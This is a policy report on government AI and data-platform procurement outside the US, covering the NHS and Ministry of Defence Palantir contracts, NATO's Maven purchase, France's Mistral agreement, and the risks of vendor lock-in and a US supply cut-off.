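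An open-weight model may well be good enough for routine work such as sorting letters or searching manuals. To find out whether it is good enough for the hardest tasks, an agency would have to test it against the best commercial models on its own work. Being able to switch to an open-weight model gives a technically capable buyer some bargaining power even if it never does so, because a supplier has to charge less than the cost of running that model. Small agencies benefit least because they have the fewest engineers.

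## Purchasing outside the United States

American allies buy much of their AI from the same companies that supply the US government. They face the same switching costs as American agencies, and a US government decision could also interrupt their supply. The best-documented case is Britain, which uses Palantir's data platform in its hospitals and armed forces.

### The NHS Federated Data Platform

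England's National Health Service (NHS) has about 205 trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Regional bodies called integrated care boards plan and pay for care. These organizations keep records in many separate systems, so a manager who wants to schedule an operation may have to open several programs to find out what the patient needs and which operating theatre is free. The Federated Data Platform brings information from these systems together in one place. Each trust has its own version and controls the data in it. NHS England, the national body, runs another version for planning.

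NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir, after an open competition. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years (Stan 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). That total is a maximum, like the ceiling on an American contract, and averages about £47 million a year.

NHS England's *Contract explainer* shows that the health service committed itself to only the first three years, from March 2024 to March 2027. It could then extend the contract by two years, and after that by one year twice. Powell (2026) notes in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that people often call the March 2027 date a "break clause". A contract with a true break clause continues unless the buyer acts to end it, but this one would end unless ministers chose to extend it. In principle, then, ministers had to make a case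 for staying, although officials still had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if they were leaving.

How many trusts use the platform depends on what counts as use. The counts below come from NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026), and the total of 205 trusts from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026):

| Measure | Trusts | Share of all trusts |
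|---|---|---|
| Signed up, end of May 2026 | 170 | 83% |
| Live on the platform, end of May 2026 | 139 | 68% |
| Benefiting from the operating-theatre tool, end of March 2026 | 39 | 19% |
| Benefiting from the tool for checking waiting times, end of March 2026 | 27 | 13% |
| Benefiting from the hospital discharge tool, end of March 2026 | 25 | 12% |
| Using the cancer tool, end of March 2026 | 5 | 2% |

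Not every trust needs every tool, and 137 trusts reported a benefit, such as easier data analysis. But a trust that has signed up and built nothing on the platform can leave easily, so the sign-up figure probably overstates both how useful the platform is and how much the health service depends on it. The programme was also slightly behind schedule. It aimed to sign up 85% of trusts, or about 174, by March 2026, but had signed up only 170 by the end of May.

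The evidence of benefits is promising but weak. NHS England counts 111,589 more patients treated in operating theatres than in the period before each trust had the tool. But Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told MPs that nobody yet knew what would have happened without the platform, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Some waiting lists also shrank because the software found patients who had died or already been treated. Removing them is useful, but Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, pointed out that this doesn't necessarily get anyone else treated sooner. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but its final report isn't due until 2029.

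### Two more years

Two parliamentary committees recommended against extending the contract. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend it by two years, to March 2029, and then end it. Campaigners treated the decision as a victory, as the title of the Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) suggests. Palantir also welcomed it, calling it "good news for patients and for the NHS".

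The government's review had reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026) objected in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that this was the wrong test. The contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends, so the health service didn't need a replacement by March 2027.

This is a strong objection, because 24 months from March 2027 is March 2029, when the extended contract will end. Ministers could have let the contract expire and kept Palantir's help for just as long. One advantage of the extension is that trusts can keep adding tools and users in the meantime, but each addition also gives the health service more to move later.

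The timetable for the replacement is tight. Frith said the formal competition would begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months:

- If it starts in July 2027, it ends around January 2029, about two months before the contract expires.
- If it starts in December 2027, it ends around June 2029, after the contract has expired.

Either way, there is little time to move 139 trusts. Rob Thompson, the health service's chief digital officer, told MPs that changing supplier usually takes one to three years, including the competition. He said "the benefits will stop as we exit", because the health service would have to pause work on the old platform while the new one caught up. The government will therefore probably need some of the support that Hegarty described. If all 24 months are available from March 2029, Palantir's software could stay in use until March 2031, the latest end date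 under the original contract.

Palantir might also win again. Frith wants more British technology and open standards, but foreign companies will be able to bid, and he didn't say whether Palantir would be one of them. In June another health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, had told the Health and Social Care Committee that when the government first looked for British companies able to do the work, "those companies simply did not exist". A year's notice of the competition may help some to develop, but a company that has never run such a platform will still struggle against Palantir, with its five years of running this one.

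### What the NHS can take with it

The health service negotiated fairly good exit terms. It owns the "canonical data model", a standard way of describing things such as dates, beds and patients across all trusts, along with the tools it commissioned. Palantir owns Foundry, the commercial product underneath. The contract covers moving data and services to another supplier, and it bars Palantir from using NHS data to train AI models or develop other products. The White House asked for roughly the same protections in its 2025 memo on lock-in, well over a year after NHS England obtained them.

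Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault that lends its customers tools. A customer who changes banks can take the contents of the deposit box but must leave the tools, and may not fully understand how they worked. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised the health service to make sure that nothing in the data model belongs to Palantir, and to get the company's assurance in writing. Ministers would do well to settle this before the competition starts, because a rival can't price the work accurately until it knows what it would inherit.

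The trusts that stand to gain most from the platform may also find it hardest to leave. Hennessy said that the platform had helped organisations that previously relied on spreadsheets and paper, and he agreed that those building from scratch were most at risk of lock-in. Trusts with mature systems gain less, but they can replace one component at a time.

Greater Manchester's care board does not use the platform, because it had already built its own system from several suppliers' products. Critics of Palantir often cite it as proof that England could manage without the company. Bartlett, in *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, calls the comparison "apples and oranges", because a regional system for planning care does a different job from software that runs a hospital's daily work. Hennessy made much the same distinction to MPs. Greater Manchester's hospitals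 do use the platform. The care board's system is good evidence that regional planners have an alternative, but weaker evidence that hospitals do.

The contract requires the companies to keep all data in Britain and bars their staff abroad from seeing personal records, but some outside engineers in Britain can get access. The National Data Guardian, an independent official who speaks for patients, raised concerns after an NHS England privacy document mentioned only NHS staff. Gill said the document was wrong and that outside access was limited in time, logged and open to audit. Allowing access on those terms is a reasonable way to run a complex system, though the mistake will have made it harder to persuade patients that the health service is in control.

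### The Ministry of Defence's direct award

The Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023) records a separate £75 million deal for Britain's armed forces to use Palantir's software at every security classification from December 2022 to November 2025.

On 18 September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence and Palantir signed a broader partnership. The government announced in *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* that Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, create up to 350 jobs and work with the armed forces on AI for planning and targeting. According to Defence Online, the partners also expected to identify opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. Both sums are possible spending, the first by Palantir and the second by the ministry, rather than contract commitments.

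The contract came at the end of the year. The ministry signed it on 30 December 2025 without holding a competition, and it runs from April 2026 to March 2029, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). It is worth £240.6 million, more than three times as much as the earlier deal of the same length:

- 2022 agreement: £75 million ÷ 3 years = £25 million a year
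- 2025 agreement: £240.6 million ÷ 3 years = £80.2 million a year

The public notices don't break the increase down, so it could reflect more users, more products or higher prices.

The ministry relied on two exceptions in the Procurement Act 2023, Britain's main law on public purchasing. One applies when only a particular supplier can do the work for technical reasons and there is no reasonable alternative. The other applies when a buyer already uses a supplier's product and switching to another would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties".

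The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), a notice published two weeks before the signing, gives the ministry's reasons for thinking the exceptions applied. The ministry's data analysis ran on an architecture that only Palantir could license and fully support. A new supplier would have to rebuild it and get security approval again, and staff would need retraining. Switching would also disrupt operations and make it harder to work with NATO and other allies that use Palantir.

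This is close to a definition of lock-in, and the ministry used it as a legal reason not to hold a competition. The explanation is probably accurate, since the same problems make any data platform hard to replace. But the notice calls the cost of changing "significant" without giving an estimate, so outsiders can't judge whether the difficulties were disproportionate. The argument will be stronger in 2029, after three more years of building on the platform, unless the ministry makes leaving easier before then.

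Defence Secretary John Healey had also signed the partnership three months before the notice appeared, and a ministry that has just announced a partnership with a supplier is poorly placed to consider alternatives seriously. UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reports that defence minister Luke Pollard later told Parliament that the Defence Secretary had made the decision on the contract, and that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part. Nothing here shows that the award was improper.

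Palantir was also advising the ministry on its purchasing rules. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, report that at about the time of the award, the company led a private review of how the ministry buys software. The review recommended less paperwork and the expansion of existing contracts without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. Suppliers often know where a purchasing system wastes time, and some of the advice may well have been good. But expanding existing contracts without competition helps the companies that hold them, so the ministry should have asked someone without such a contract to lead the review, or at least published it.

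British law requires departments to publish a contract within 90 days or state that they are withholding it for security or commercial reasons. Amin (2026) found in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that the ministry had done neither for this contract. It had offered a redacted copy on request and later blamed an administrative error.

The British government as a whole had spent or committed at least £992 million with Palantir by October 2026, according to Colbert (2026) in *Revealed*. Some departments have stopped using the company. Gill told MPs that the housing ministry had ended its use of Palantir for the Homes for Ukraine scheme, which matched refugees with hosts. That was a much smaller job than running hospital or military data, so it is better evidence that the government is willing to leave than of how hard the larger moves would be.

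### NATO's version of Maven

NATO announced in April 2025 that its communications agency had bought a version of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March, six months after setting out what it needed, and described it as one of the fastest in its history. It didn't disclose the price.

The purchase was for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations from a headquarters in Belgium. A member country that wants Palantir's software for its own armed forces has to arrange that separately, as Britain has.

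A shared system has military value. If a British headquarters and a NATO headquarters describe an airfield in the same way, they can exchange information about it without converting it between formats. But sharing a system also spreads dependence from one ally to the next, because each country that joins makes the software more useful to the others and gives them another reason to stay. Nine months after NATO bought Maven, Britain cited compatibility with allied Palantir systems as a reason for not considering another supplier.

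Allies could get much of the same benefit from common data formats that any company's software could use, but this would take longer than six months because the members would first have to agree on the formats. A commercial product already comes with one, which is a large part of its appeal to an alliance of more than 30 countries.

### France, Germany and Switzerland

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement, the European equivalent of a contract vehicle, with the French developer Mistral AI. The agreement gives the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, which will run on infrastructure that France controls.

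The agreement also concentrates purchasing in one company. French offices can now buy Mistral's language models more easily than anyone else's. France accepts dependence on a French company to reduce its dependence on American ones. It probably gives up some performance, since Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones. The difference may not matter much for translating documents or searching manuals. Mistral has released many of its models with open weights, which gives France some protection if the company fails or changes hands.

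France cares a great deal about independence, but it has evidently found an American data platform harder to replace than an AI model. In December 2025, a few weeks before the Mistral announcement, Palantir said that France's domestic intelligence agency had renewed its contract for three years. The agency first turned to Palantir after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris and has wanted a French replacement for years.

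Press reports in 2026 described a Franco-German effort to build a rival to Palantir. Two large customers could give a new product enough work to survive, which most European start-ups lack. France and Germany would also have to agree on what the product should do, and joint European defence projects have often become slow and expensive at that stage. The new product would then have to take over the data connections that agencies have built on Palantir's software.

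The Swiss magazine *Republik* reported in December 2025 that Palantir had spent years approaching Swiss federal offices without success, and that an army staff report had advised looking for alternatives. The army's experts thought they couldn't rule out American access to sensitive data, and worried about relying on Palantir's specialists in a crisis. Palantir disputed the magazine's account.

The worry about access has some basis in law. American courts can order a US company to hand over data that it controls, even if the servers are abroad. How far such an order reaches data in a customer's own installation depends on who holds the encryption keys and who can log in. Switzerland could also refuse more easily than most of its neighbours, because it isn't a member of NATO and has less need to connect its systems to those of American forces.

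### If Washington cut off supply

The four main purchases compare roughly as follows:

| Purchase | Cost | What the buyer gets | Control of data | Exposure to a US cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS platform | Up to £330 million over seven years | Tools for waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges | Data in Britain, and an NHS-owned data model | High for the software, lower for the data |
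| British defence agreement | £240.6 million over three years | Data analysis for planning and live operations | Unclear without the contract | High |
| NATO's Maven | Not disclosed | A shared command and targeting system | Unclear from the announcement | High, though a cut-off would also hurt US forces |
| French agreement with Mistral | Not disclosed | Language models for the whole ministry | French-controlled infrastructure | Low for the models, higher for the chips they run on |

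A government that stores its data domestically can still lose access to the software that uses it. If the United States barred Palantir from serving British hospitals, the patient records would stay in Britain and trusts would keep the original systems that the platform draws on, but they would lose updates, technical support and possibly the right to use the software. Software on a customer's own servers might keep working for months without updates, while an agency could lose access to a model in an American company's cloud on the day of the ban.

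When export controls ended public access to Fable in June 2026, an allied agency that had built its work around the model would have had to replace it immediately, even though the controls weren't aimed at allies. By contrast, the Pentagon's staff had months to stop using Claude.

Deliberately cutting off a NATO member seems unlikely, because it would disrupt American operations that depend on allies and frighten off Palantir's other foreign customers. A threat is more plausible, because it is easy to make and doesn't have to be carried out. An ally in a dispute over trade or military bases could face the kind of pressure that the Pentagon put on Anthropic, without the prospect of relief from an American court or election.

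None of these contracts gives an ally the same access to frontier AI as the US government. Britain and NATO are mainly buying data platforms, not frontier models. American officials also see some models before release, and developers may not be free to show those models to allies. Palantir mostly helps allies use their own data better. That is useful, and for a hospital that previously relied on spreadsheets, it may matter more than having the newest model.

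Britain will soon have an unusual chance to bargain, because both of its large Palantir contracts expire in March 2029. If the health service and the Ministry of Defence agreed on common terms for exporting data and workflows, a rival could develop one method of moving customers off Palantir and use it for both. The health service has said it will hold a competition, but the ministry has announced no such plan. Under the law it used in 2025, the ministry could again decide against a competition because changing supplier would be difficult.
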